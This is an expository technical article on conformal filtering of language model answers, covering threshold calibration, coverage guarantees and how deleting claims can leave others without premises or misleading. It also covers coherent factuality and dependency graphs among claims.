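# Logical dependencies among claims in conformal filtering of language model reasoning

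## How conformal filtering removes doubtful claims

Conformal filtering edits a language model's answers so that, with a probability the user chooses, nothing false remains in them. It splits an answer into separate statements, estimates how doubtful each one is, and deletes those whose doubtfulness exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using earlier answers that people have checked by hand. A short statistical argument shows that the guarantee also holds for answers nobody has checked.

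Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed the method and tested it on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Their version evaluates each statement separately. This is mostly harmless for a list of facts about a person, but in an argument or a calculation, the filter may delete a statement that a surviving one depends on. Many later papers try to fix this problem, and all of them build on the basic procedure.

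### Claims and risk scores

A claim is one atomic statement, such as "Lincoln was the 16th president" or a single step of a calculation. Nobody has a formal rule for where one claim stops and the next begins. Mohri and Hashimoto prompted GPT-4 to break an answer into small, independent claims without adding anything, and later researchers have mostly done something similar.

Each claim then gets a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. (Many papers instead use a confidence score, which is 1 minus risk if risk runs from 0 to 1.) The scoring method that worked best for Mohri and Hashimoto gives a low risk score to claims that recur across repeated answers. They had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers could differ, and then check each original claim against each new answer. The idea is that a model tends to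 repeat a fact it has learned, while an invented birth date tends to change from one answer to the next. Five resamples leave many claims tied, so they broke ties by asking GPT-4 how confident it was in each claim.

The filter itself is one line. Write $\rho(c)$ for the risk score of claim $c$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. The filter keeps

$$F_\tau = \{c : \rho(c) < \tau\}$$

and deletes the rest. (Some authors keep claims that sit exactly on the threshold, as in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026). If tiny random noise breaks the ties, the choice makes no difference to the guarantee.) Lowering $\tau$ makes the filter stricter, and a low enough $\tau$ deletes everything, which amounts to answering "I don't know".

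The guarantee holds however bad the risk score is, even for random scores, which Mohri and Hashimoto included as a baseline. But with a bad score, the filter has to remove many true claims before it gets to the false ones.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from split conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching error bounds to any predictive model. It usually outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will tolerate. "Split" means that the data used to set the threshold are separate from those used to build the score.

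Nobody can list all possible answers to an open question, so it is not obvious how to apply conformal prediction to prose. Mohri and Hashimoto address this by letting a piece of text represent the set of all statements that entail it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky", which is the truth, so the first statement is correct. Deleting claims makes a text less specific and its set larger, so a filter can act as a conformal predictor without anyone writing the sets out.

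The calibration goes like this. Take $n$ questions with the model's answers, and have people mark every claim in them as true or false. For each answer, find the false claim with the lowest risk score, which is to say the falsehood that best fooled the scorer. Any threshold at or below that score clears the answer of false claims (and perhaps of some true ones). Turn it into a measure of how strict the filter has to be for answer $i$:

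$$r_i = 1 - \min\{\rho(c) : c \text{ is a false claim in answer } i\},$$

with $r_i = -\infty$ if the answer has no false claims and no deletion is necessary. On the confidence scale $r_i$ is just the highest confidence given to any false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto compute it by sorting the claims from most to least confident and reading down the list until they hit the first false one.

Now sort the $n$ values from smallest to largest and take the $k$-th, where

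$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value $\hat q$. It is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil / n$ quantile of the calibration scores, and the threshold for every new answer is $\tau = 1 - \hat q$.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are nine labelled answers. Two contain no false claims, so their $r$ values are $-\infty$, and the other seven have $r$ values of 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. For $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$. The eighth smallest value is 0.70, so the filter keeps claims with risk below 0.30. If a new answer has four claims with risks 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, the filter removes the last two. For $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 9, the threshold drops to 0.15, and the filter keeps only the first claim.

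### Why the rule works

The argument's one assumption is that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that independent draws from one source are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The argument does not cover a threshold set on biographies and then applied to algebra.

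Because the scoring method was fixed before calibration, exchangeable examples give exchangeable values of $r$. Imagine lining up all $n+1$ of them in order, including the unknown $r_{n+1}$ of the new answer. If there are no ties, the new value is equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ places. It is no larger than $\hat q$ exactly when it lands in one of the first $k$, and in that case the filter is strict enough to remove every false claim from the new answer. So

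$$P(r_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}.$$

Rounding up never lowers a number and never raises it by more than 1, which gives both bounds at once:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{no false claim survives}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower bound is the guarantee to the user, but it holds on average over questions and calibration sets, not for any particular topic. The upper bound limits how conservative the filter can be. It also requires that a stricter threshold always keep a subset of the claims a looser one keeps. Simply deleting claims by score meets this requirement.

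The condition about ties matters because all the answers with no false claims tie at $-\infty$. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, ran the filter on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with 30 calibration answers, so the upper bound for a target of 80% would be about 83%. But on the TriviaQA dataset of trivia questions, 85% of the model's answers had every claim supported before any filtering, and deleting claims cannot lower that percentage. The upper bound is meaningful only when the unfiltered model falls short of the target.

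### Too few labelled answers

Suppose we use the same nine labelled answers but set $\alpha = 0.05$. The rule gives $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.95 \rceil = \lceil 9.5 \rceil = 10$, but there is no tenth smallest score because there are only nine. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the quantile to $+\infty$ in such cases. With an infinite threshold, the filter deletes every claim in every answer.

With nine calibration answers, the new answer has a one-in-ten chance of needing a stricter threshold than any of them. The nine calibration scores don't show how much stricter, so no finite threshold chosen from them can guarantee a target above 90%. In general, the rule gives a usable threshold only when $\alpha \ge 1/(n+1)$, so a 95% target needs at least 19 labelled answers and a 99% target needs at least 99.

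An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. A filter can therefore reach any target for coverage (the share of filtered answers that meet the standard) by removing every claim, so coverage is not very informative without retention (how many of the original claims remain).

### How much survives

Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 questions from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for short biographies), NaturalQuestions (real Google queries) and MATH (mathematics problems). They labelled GPT-4's claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels from earlier work, and they counted any claim they could not verify as an error. They then split each dataset at random into 25 calibration and 25 test answers, and repeated this a thousand times. The share of error-free answers followed the target closely.

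In their experiments, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claim from 30% to 80% on FActScore, from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions and from 75% to 95% on MATH, while keeping most of the claims. Reaching 80% on the FActScore biographies required removing about half the claims. A gain of about 15 points required removing about a quarter of them on NaturalQuestions and only about a tenth on MATH. One biography of a Romanian activist and historian was reduced to his name, his dates, his region and the fact that he was a political activist.

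Better models have not made the trade-off go away. Rehman and Yeh had GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia before answering, with 60 questions per dataset (HotpotQA's questions need several pieces of evidence). Their results, in percent:

| Dataset | Answers fully supported, unfiltered | Claims kept, 80% target | Claims kept, 90% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Answers with any claim left, 95% target |
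|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81 | 93 | 62 | 24 | 36 |
| NaturalQuestions | 65 | 63 | 36 | 11 | 17 |
| TriviaQA | 85 | 98 | 70 | 43 | 51 |

The collapse at 95% is partly due to the small calibration set. With 30 calibration answers, $k$ is 30, so the worst one sets the threshold for every answer. Some of the loss may also come from the risk score, which was based on the similarity between claims and retrieved passages and involved no resampling. Empty answers also count toward the 95% target because they contain no unsupported claims. Of the few NaturalQuestions answers that still had claims at that target, only 89% were fully supported.

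Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, reduced the amount of text lost to filtering in two ways. They learned a better score by optimising a weighted combination of four existing ones, which raised the average share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39% at a 10% error rate. They also let the guarantee vary from prompt to prompt. When GPT-3.5 was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed almost all of its answer, but lowering the guarantee to 63% allowed nearly all of it to stay. The user sees the lower percentage, which the method calibrates so that, among similar prompts, answers issued at 70 to 80% are free of false claims about that often.

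### Putting the answer back together

The filter leaves a list of claims, but a user wants prose, so Mohri and Hashimoto gave the list back to GPT-4 and told it to merge the claims, using all of them and adding nothing. The prompt's wording differed by dataset. For biographies, they told GPT-4 to say that it did not know enough if the list was empty. For MATH, they told it that the steps might not solve the problem but could still help someone trying to solve it.

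GPT-4 did not always follow the instructions for merging the remaining claims. In one example, the original answer evaluated $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$ and got the middle term wrong. The filter removed that step and the final sum. The merged text then contained a line that was not in the original answer, $i + i^{-25} + i$. The line is correct and rather useful, but nobody had scored or labelled it.

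The calibration rules this sort of thing out by assumption. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the reference knowledge supports the merged text exactly when it supports each claim in the list. That saves a great deal of labour, since annotators can judge each claim once and never have to read the many texts that different thresholds would produce. (They also give a slower procedure without the assumption: merge the most confident claim, then the top two, then the top three, and have someone judge each merged text until one fails.)

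Under the same assumption, an answer counts as factual for the guarantee exactly when each of its claims is true when judged alone. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) named this standard independent factuality in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. They accept it for pure recall, such as biographies, but reject it for reasoning. For reasoning they require coherent factuality, which means that each kept claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the kept claims before it.

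Mohri and Hashimoto recognized that the steps of a solution are connected. They reported that the steps that survived filtering in their MATH experiments were cohesive, and suggested that one could also restrict the filter to returning only the first several steps of a solution. Their guarantee requires neither cohesion nor this restriction, because under independent factuality a correct step still counts as correct after the filter has deleted its premise.

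## Recognising when a removed claim leaves others unsupported

Rubin-Toles and colleagues give examples of several ways deleting one claim can undermine the rest. They run the same GPT-4 answers through Mohri and Hashimoto's claim-by-claim filter and through their own, which also deletes any claim that has lost something it relies on, and print the results in pairs. The questions come from MATH and from FELM, a set of reasoning word problems.

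### A missing premise

One MATH problem gives three points on a line, $(2,-5)$, $(p,-14)$ and $(p+2,-17)$. The point $(13,q)$ lies on the same line, and the task is to find $p+q$. GPT-4 answered in eight steps, and both filters worked to a 90% target:

| Step | Correct? | Survives claim-by-claim filter | Survives premise-keeping filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is $-3/2$ | yes | yes | yes |
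| 2. The slope is also $-9/(p-2)$ | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Setting these equal gives $-3/2 = -9/(p-2)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. So $p = 8$ | yes | no | no |
| 5. The slope is also $(q+5)/11$ | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. Setting this equal to $-3/2$ gives $-3/2 = (q+5)/11$ | yes | yes | yes |
| 7. So $q = -16.5$ | no | no | no |
| 8. So $p+q = -8.5$ | no | no | no |

GPT-4 did not subtract 5 in step 7. The correct value of $q$ is $-21.5$, which makes the sum $-13.5$. Both filters remove the two wrong steps, but the claim-by-claim filter also removes step 2. Step 3 then sets "these" equal although only one slope precedes it, and $-9/(p-2)$ appears without a derivation. All four remaining lines are true, so the output is correct under independent factuality. The premise-keeping filter also removes a true claim, $p=8$, but no remaining claim relies on it.

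Some gaps hardly matter. In another MATH answer, the claim-by-claim filter dropped the step that turns $42/3$ into 14, which most readers can supply. In a FELM problem about the cost of physical therapy, it dropped the step that multiplies two hours by $125 an hour. The filtered answer still gave the number of sessions, 12, and stated that the patient paid $250 \times 12$. A reader can work out where the 250 came from, but only by redoing that part of the problem.

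### A reference to nothing

Another MATH problem asks for the annual interest rate that turns $1,000 into $1,225 in three years. GPT-4 began with the compound interest formula, $A = P(1+r/n)^{nt}$, then explained the symbols, substituted the numbers and correctly got 7%. The claim-by-claim filter deleted the formula. The filtered answer opens with "In the formula, A is the amount of money accumulated after n years", and later substitutes values into a formula the reader hasn't seen.

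The filter also deleted the definition of $n$, the number of times a year that interest compounds. In the sentence about $A$, GPT-4 had mistakenly written "n years" instead of "t years". Without the definition, that mistake is the only explanation of $n$, and a few lines later the answer sets $n=1$ and $t=3$. The premise-keeping filter restored the formula and the definition, but it doesn't correct the premises it keeps. The mistake remained, so the output gives $n$ two incompatible meanings.

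This fault differs slightly from the one in the slope problem. The compound interest formula is common knowledge, so the substitution is arguably justified, but the reader isn't told what "the formula" refers to. Splitting an answer into independent claims should prevent this, but here GPT-4 did the splitting and left the phrase in.

### A gap before the answer

A third MATH problem asks for the smallest real $x$ in the domain of $g(x) = \sqrt{(x-3)^2-(x-8)^2}$. Both filters kept the opening steps, which say that the expression under the root must be nonnegative and factor it to get

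$$(x-3+x-8)(x-3-(x-8)) \ge 0.$$

The next step simplifies this to $(2x-11)(5) \ge 0$, which makes the answer, $11/2$, easy to see. The claim-by-claim filter deleted that step and kept the answer, while the premise-keeping filter did the opposite.

A reader who needs the number will prefer the claim-by-claim output, which is correct, but readers who want to check the reasoning, or have no reason to trust the number, will probably prefer the other output and work out the last step themselves.

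The same thing happened with a FELM problem about a woman who saves a quarter of her $2,000 monthly pay for shoes that cost $1,000 a pair. The claim-by-claim filter went straight from $500 a month to six pairs a year. The premise-keeping filter stopped at the yearly savings of $6,000. (GPT-4 had introduced that step as multiplying the number of pairs by 12, although it multiplied dollars, and the muddle survived.)

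### A true claim that came from a false one

A true claim can also depend on a false claim that has been removed. In one solution that Rubin-Toles and colleagues discuss, the fifth claim is false and suggests that the answer is 0. The sixth claim is derived from the fifth but happens to be true. A filter that judges each claim separately can remove the fifth and keep the sixth, which leaves the reader with an isolated claim from a failed line of reasoning.

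This might matter when, for example, a pupil simplifies $16/64$ by crossing out the two sixes and gets $1/4$. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid because it would wrongly turn $26/64$ into $2/4$. If a filter deletes the line about crossing out the sixes, the correct equation remains with no sign that the pupil reached it by luck.

### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues define coherent factuality for an ordered list of claims. Let $X$ be the question, $C_{\text{true}}$ the accepted background knowledge, and $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ the kept claims in the order in which the reader meets them. The list is coherently factual if, for every $i$ from 1 to $n$,

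$$y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),\ X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}.$$

The first claim must follow from the question and background knowledge alone, while each later claim can also follow from the claims before it. Independent factuality does not depend on the order of the claims.

The coherent standard is the stricter of the two. If $y_1$ follows from true premises, then it is true, so $y_2$ also follows from true premises, and so on down the list. The slope problem shows that a list of true claims can still fail the coherent standard.

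A claim can depend only on what precedes it, so in the slope problem, step 3 cannot come before step 2. But steps 5 and 6 could come before both, since they depend only on the given points and step 1.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues do not formally define "deducible" but leave it to human judgement, because it depends on the reader and the question. A mathematician may see at once that a claim follows when a schoolchild does not. In the square-root problem, a mathematician would probably accept $11/2$ straight after the factored inequality, but a teacher marking homework might not. The question also affects what counts as background knowledge. One can normally assume that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, unless the task is to prove it.

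If an ordering is coherently factual, so is every prefix of it (the first few claims, up to any point). The condition on $y_i$ depends only on the claims before it, and cutting the list after $y_m$ leaves those claims unchanged for each $i \le m$, so $y_i$ is still deducible. Deleting claims from the end is therefore always safe, which supports Mohri and Hashimoto's suggestion of returning only the first several steps. Deleting a claim from the middle is riskier because it removes a possible premise for every claim that follows.

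Cutting from the end can discard correct steps. If GPT-4 had made an error at step 4 of the slope problem, ending the answer there would have removed steps 5 and 6, which are correct and do not use $p$. To keep them, a filter needs a record of which claims depend on which.

The definition rules out a missing premise, at least when the reader could not supply it, and requires the answer to introduce a variable before using it. It does not reliably rule out true claims that were derived from false ones. The equation $16/64 = 1/4$ follows from ordinary arithmetic, so it passes however the pupil reached it. A filter that removes such claims does so because its dependency map happens to link them to the mistake.

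The definition doesn't require claims to be relevant. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that a logically consistent non-sequitur would pass, but say that in practice the responses from the models they studied were always attempts to answer the question. They don't require completeness either, and could hardly do so, because the prefix property means that even an empty list passes. At a 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs from their filter contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the claim-by-claim filter.

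### True but misleading

The definition also does nothing to protect qualifications, which matter less in algebra than in explanatory prose. Suppose a biography contains these two claims:

1. A court convicted her of fraud in 1990.
2. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1992.

Suppose an answer claims that someone was convicted of a crime and that the conviction was later overturned on appeal, and both claims are true. If a filter deletes the second claim, the first is still true and needs no premise, so the answer meets both standards of factuality. But it badly misleads the reader, who will think the conviction stands. The second claim relies on the first, since there must be a conviction to overturn, but not the other way round. A filter that keeps the premises of every claim it retains will therefore never keep the appeal without the conviction, but it can keep the conviction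 without the appeal.

Risk scores based on resampling could make this more likely. The conviction may appear in every resampled answer and the appeal in only some, which would make the appeal look more doubtful. It is unclear how often conformal filters do this in practice, but research on related tasks gives some idea of the danger.

The closest comparison is extractive summarisation, in which a program shortens a text by selecting sentences from it and adding nothing. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, checked 1,600 such summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Two annotators read each summary against its article. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries, although every word came from the source:

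| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar phrase with no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A linking word or fragment without the context it needs | 10.7% |
| A pronoun or similar phrase that now points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A linking word or fragment that now joins the wrong things | 1.1% |
| Some other misleading impression | 4.9% |

(The shares add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries had several problems.)

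One of the articles, about trash on Mount Everest, said that most climbers fail to reach the top but leave their trash behind, and that this is why an Indian army team planned a clean-up. One system's summary dropped the sentences about trash, so "That's why" follows the statement that most climbers fail, and the army seems to be going up because of the failures. Another summary placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which reads as if they died cleaning up, though they had died trying to reach the summit.

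The most common problem that Zhang and colleagues found is a dangling reference, as in the compound-interest example. Conformal filters should have this problem less often, because the splitting step is supposed to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. The 4.9% of summaries counted as misleading are closer to the conviction example. That figure is conservative, because it includes only the 79 summaries that both annotators called misleading, while at least one annotator called 149 misleading. The system with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article, which fits the point about prefixes. The systems in the study are old, but a newer model that also selected sentences without their context would have the same problem.

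Checking each fact separately cannot detect this kind of problem. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with misleading stories made from true statements. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events and had GPT-4o mini narrate them as if they had happened in that order. In one original story, a man's violence comes before a break-up and the woman's later outing with someone else. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so she seems to have provoked him.

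They then tested how well automatic evaluators could tell the honest summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect performance scores 100. FactScore, which splits a text into atomic facts and verifies each one, scored 50.45. GPT-4o mini did best, scoring 64.23 when it read the whole text at once. Newer models would probably do better at this, but FactScore's result has more to do with its design, because splitting the story discards the order of events before any checking begins. A conformal filter that leaves claims in their original order would not produce these shuffled stories. But its labels come from the same kind of claim-by-claim judgement, so calibration would not count a misleading combination as an error.

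Models often fail to detect what is missing, even when given the full context. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture. Half are accurate but give an impression that the full article does not support. One preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on lawbreakers, but the article is mostly about public concern that heavy-handed operations were hurting ordinary immigrants.

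Given both the preview and the article, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B caught 42% of the misleading previews and its much larger 235B version caught 76%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues found that the usual cause was a local omission, such as missing background, and seldom a wholesale reframing of the story. The benchmark contains only cases on which two stronger models agreed, so performance on murkier ones may be worse. (The even split is by design and does not indicate how common misleading previews are.)

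A language model can also drop qualifications when it rewrites a text, even without a filter. This matters for conformal filtering because a language model usually splits the answer into claims and merges those that remain. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about a stated share of patients becoming a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. For a set of medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies increased overgeneralisation.

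Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but more recent ones have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied seven systems that search for sources and write long cited reports. They call a claim smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole does not justify a claim that strong or broad. For example, one report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than another. A paper it cited reports that people preferred the first method's images, but the paper's results table shows that this method did worse on a standard benchmark.

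For every system and dataset, at least 22% of the main conclusions were smoothed enough to mislead. The share was roughly half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A language model assigned the scores, and one human annotator agreed with only 62% of its verdicts that a claim was materially smoothed, so the true shares may be lower. A calibration label of "true" would not catch smoothing because, as Singha Roy and colleagues point out, a claim can be supported by every document it cites and still be smoothed.

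How much lost context matters depends on who uses the claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a test for fact-checking in which missing context is a problem only if adding it back would change the verdict from true to false or from false to true. This suits a fact-checker, who wants a verdict on each claim, but a reader forming an opinion of the woman needs a stricter test. The claim that she was convicted passes the fact-checking test because it is true whether or not the appeal is mentioned.

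### When claims can stand alone

Judging claims separately works well when none of them is a reason for another, as in biographies, the standard example. A person's birthplace does not follow from their profession, so deleting either claim leaves the other as well supported as before. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw dependency graphs for the FActScore biographies, with arrows from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which a claim indirectly relies on itself. They attribute this to such answers having no inherent direction for a graph to capture.

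Independence is therefore harmless as far as premises go, but deleting a claim from a biography can still do harm, as the overturned conviction shows. The news articles that Zhang and colleagues used are also mostly plain reporting, yet selecting sentences from them caused problems in almost a third of the summaries.

Treating claims as independent is harder to defend when an answer combines several pieces of evidence, but some recent systems still do it. Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that searches up to three times before answering, basing each new query on what it has already found. They note that a mistake at one stage can affect later ones. Yet their filter scores each claim separately, using the claim's similarity to the retrieved documents and the documents' similarity to the question, and decides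 whether to delete it without considering the other claims.

At a 95% target, the filter kept between 4% and 31% of the claims, depending on the model and dataset. With GPT-4o mini on NaturalQuestions, only about one answer in ten had any text left, and 72% of those were fully supported, which Rehman and Yeh define as having evidence for each remaining claim. An answer can still count as fully supported if the filter deletes the fact that links two documents but keeps the conclusion drawn from them.

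## Drawing the graph of which claims depend on which

A filter that keeps premises needs a dependency graph, whose arrows run from premises to the claims that rely on them. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses the standard proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational as an example, where an arrow runs from "$p^2 = 2q^2$" to "$p^2$ is even".

The graph must have no cycles, since a claim cannot be one of its own premises. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) assume nothing else about its shape. They define a claim's ancestors as all the claims from which a path of arrows leads to it. A set of claims is ancestor-closed if it contains every ancestor of each of its members. If the graph is right, a filter that returns only ancestor-closed sets never keeps a claim without its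 premises, but in practice a language model draws the graph and may get it wrong.

### The ideal graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues start from a graph that only a hypothetical oracle could draw. The oracle has all the relevant background knowledge and can tell whether any claim follows from any others. It begins with a single point, $v_{\text{true}}$, which stands for the question and the background knowledge together. It adds the claims that follow from $v_{\text{true}}$ alone, then keeps adding claims that follow from anything already placed, drawing arrows to each claim from its premises. It stops when nothing more follows.

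In the slope problem from the previous section, steps 1, 2 and 5 follow directly from the points given in the question. Steps 3 and 6 come next, and then step 4, which gives $p = 8$. Steps 7 and 8 are false, so they never join the graph. (As printed, the algorithm draws arrows to a new claim only from the batch placed just before it. A claim that also needs an older premise could then end up with no path from that premise. Drawing arrows from every premise used avoids this.)

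A filter with such a graph would not need risk scores or calibration. It would return everything connected to $v_{\text{true}}$, premises first. In the slope problem it would keep six steps, one more than the premise-keeping filter kept. But the oracle has to work out which claims are sound to draw the graph, which is the problem the filter was supposed to solve.

### A graph that is good enough

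Rubin-Toles and colleagues actually use what they call an approximate graph, which has no $v_{\text{true}}$ and doesn't show which claims are true. It has to meet two conditions. Let $A$ and $B$ be ancestor-closed sets, and say that an ordering respects the arrows if every claim comes after its ancestors.

1. If some ordering of $A$ is coherently factual, then so is every ordering of $A$ that respects the arrows.
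2. If no ordering of $A$ is coherently factual, and $B$ contains $A$, then no ordering of $B$ is coherently factual either.

In symbols, write $O(A)$ for the set of all orderings of $A$, $O_G(A)$ for those that respect the arrows of the graph $G$, and $C$ for the set of coherently factual orderings. Then

$$O(A) \cap C \neq \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; O_G(A) \subseteq C,$$

$$O(A) \cap C = \varnothing \text{ and } A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; O(B) \cap C = \varnothing.$$

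Condition 1 means the arrows capture enough of the reasoning that the claims make sense in any order that follows the arrows. Condition 2 means adding claims to a faulty set never fixes it, so loosening the filter cannot turn a bad answer into a good one.

A graph with a missing arrow can violate both conditions. Suppose the graph for the slope problem lacks the arrow from step 2 to step 3. Steps 1 and 3 then form an ancestor-closed set, but no ordering of them is coherent, because step 3 uses a slope that only step 2 derives. Adding step 2 makes the set coherent, which violates condition 2. Condition 1 also fails, because the order 1, 3, 2 respects the remaining arrows but puts a premise after its conclusion.

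Adding arrows to a valid graph leaves it valid, unless they create a cycle. A needless arrow from step 2 to step 5, for example, only reduces the number of ancestor-closed sets and permitted orderings, and those that remain already met the conditions. But a filter that removes step 2 must now also remove step 5, and then step 6, which relies on step 5. Extra arrows can therefore make the filter remove true claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues prefer this risk to that of missing arrows, which can make the output incoherent.

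The extreme case is a straight chain, $1 \to 2 \to \cdots \to N$, in which every claim relies on all the claims before it. If an answer never states a conclusion before its premises, the chain meets both conditions, and drawing it doesn't require a model. Its ancestor-closed sets are the first $k$ claims, for any $k$, so a filter that uses the chain cuts off the end of the answer, as Mohri and Hashimoto suggested. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the chain on MATH, it kept fewer claims than model-drawn graphs at most error rates. It did better on the FELM word problems, probably because their solutions are closer to linear.

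### When new evidence defeats an old inference

An ordering that respects the arrows can still put other claims between a premise and its conclusion. Condition 1 therefore needs an assumption, which Rubin-Toles and colleagues call superstring deducibility. If a claim follows from some set of claims, it must also follow from any coherently factual list that contains them all. They describe the assumption as benign, and it is in mathematics, where $2x = 6$ implies $x = 3$ whatever else has been proved.

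It is less safe for everyday explanations. Consider these claims:

1. The lawn was wet this morning.
2. So it rained overnight.
3. The sprinkler ran at 5 a.m.

Someone who accepts a wet lawn as sufficient reason to believe it rained will say that claim 2 (rain) follows from claim 1 (the wet lawn), but not once they know about the sprinkler (claim 3). The definition compares each claim only with those before it, so the order 1, 2, 3 is coherently factual and the order 1, 3, 2 is not. If the graph's only arrow runs from claim 1 to claim 2, both orders respect it, and condition 1 fails.

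An arrow from the rain to the sprinkler would restore the condition by forcing the sprinkler to come last. But the sprinkler doesn't rely on the rain, and the arrow would still let a filter keep the rain and delete the sprinkler. The reader would then be more confident of the rain than the full answer justifies. As with the overturned conviction in the previous section, the deleted claim is an objection to the surviving claim, not a premise of it.

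The assumption holds if "deducible" means strict logical consequence, because rain then never followed from the wet lawn. But this standard would also reject most medical diagnoses and historical explanations, since further evidence could overturn them. A less strict option is to weaken the claim so that the new evidence doesn't make it false. For example, "the wet lawn is some evidence of rain" remains true whether or not the sprinkler was on.

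A richer graph could record the objection. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 kinds of arrow to map the long reasoning that models write before they answer. An "attack" arrow runs from a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. In one example, a model calculates the mass of a chemical group as 31, writes "Wait", and corrects it to 45. *ReasoningFlow* also labels assumptions, such as the false supposition that opens a proof by contradiction, because the steps that follow hold only under that assumption. A filter could use attack arrows to remove a refuted claim or to keep the refutation with it. The graphs of Rubin-Toles and colleagues have only one kind of arrow, so a filter that uses them can do neither.

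### Asking a model for the graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the numbered claims and two worked examples, and asked for a square table of zeros and ones called an adjacency matrix. Row $j$ has a 1 in column $i$ if claim $j$ relies on claim $i$. One of the worked examples asks how many vertical asymptotes the graph of $y = x/(x^2+1)$ has. Its claims are roughly these:

1. Vertical asymptotes occur exactly where the denominator is zero.
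2. The equation to solve is therefore $x^2+1=0$.
3. But $x^2+1$ is positive whatever real number $x$ is.
4. The graph therefore has no vertical asymptotes.

The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is empty because claim 1 is background knowledge. The last row shows that claim 4 relies on claims 2 and 3. Claim 4 also relies on claim 1, but the matrix doesn't need an entry for this because claim 1 is already an ancestor through claim 2.

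The third row is more debatable. The expression $x^2+1$ is positive whether or not anyone is looking for asymptotes, so claim 3 needs no link to claim 2 in the ideal graph. The prompt's explanation for the link is that the check in claim 3 derives from the equation in claim 2. This example leads GPT-4o to record what led to a claim as well as what justifies it. The prompt also includes an instruction to look for implicit links and a warning that a claim connected to nothing is unlikely. The example and these instructions encourage extra arrows, which are a safer mistake than missing ones.

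The other worked example tries to find the zeros of $y = x^2+2x+15$ by factoring it as $(x+3)(x-5)$, which is wrong, and the remaining claims rely on this error. The matrix still has an arrow from each claim to the next, and GPT-4o is instructed in the prompt to ignore correctness and record only which claims use which. (The prompt's correction, $(x-3)(x+5)$, is also wrong, since it expands to $x^2+2x-15$, but this doesn't affect the arrows.) Half of the resulting graphs that contained any false claims had arrows between false claims. Neither condition requires these arrows, but they are useful.

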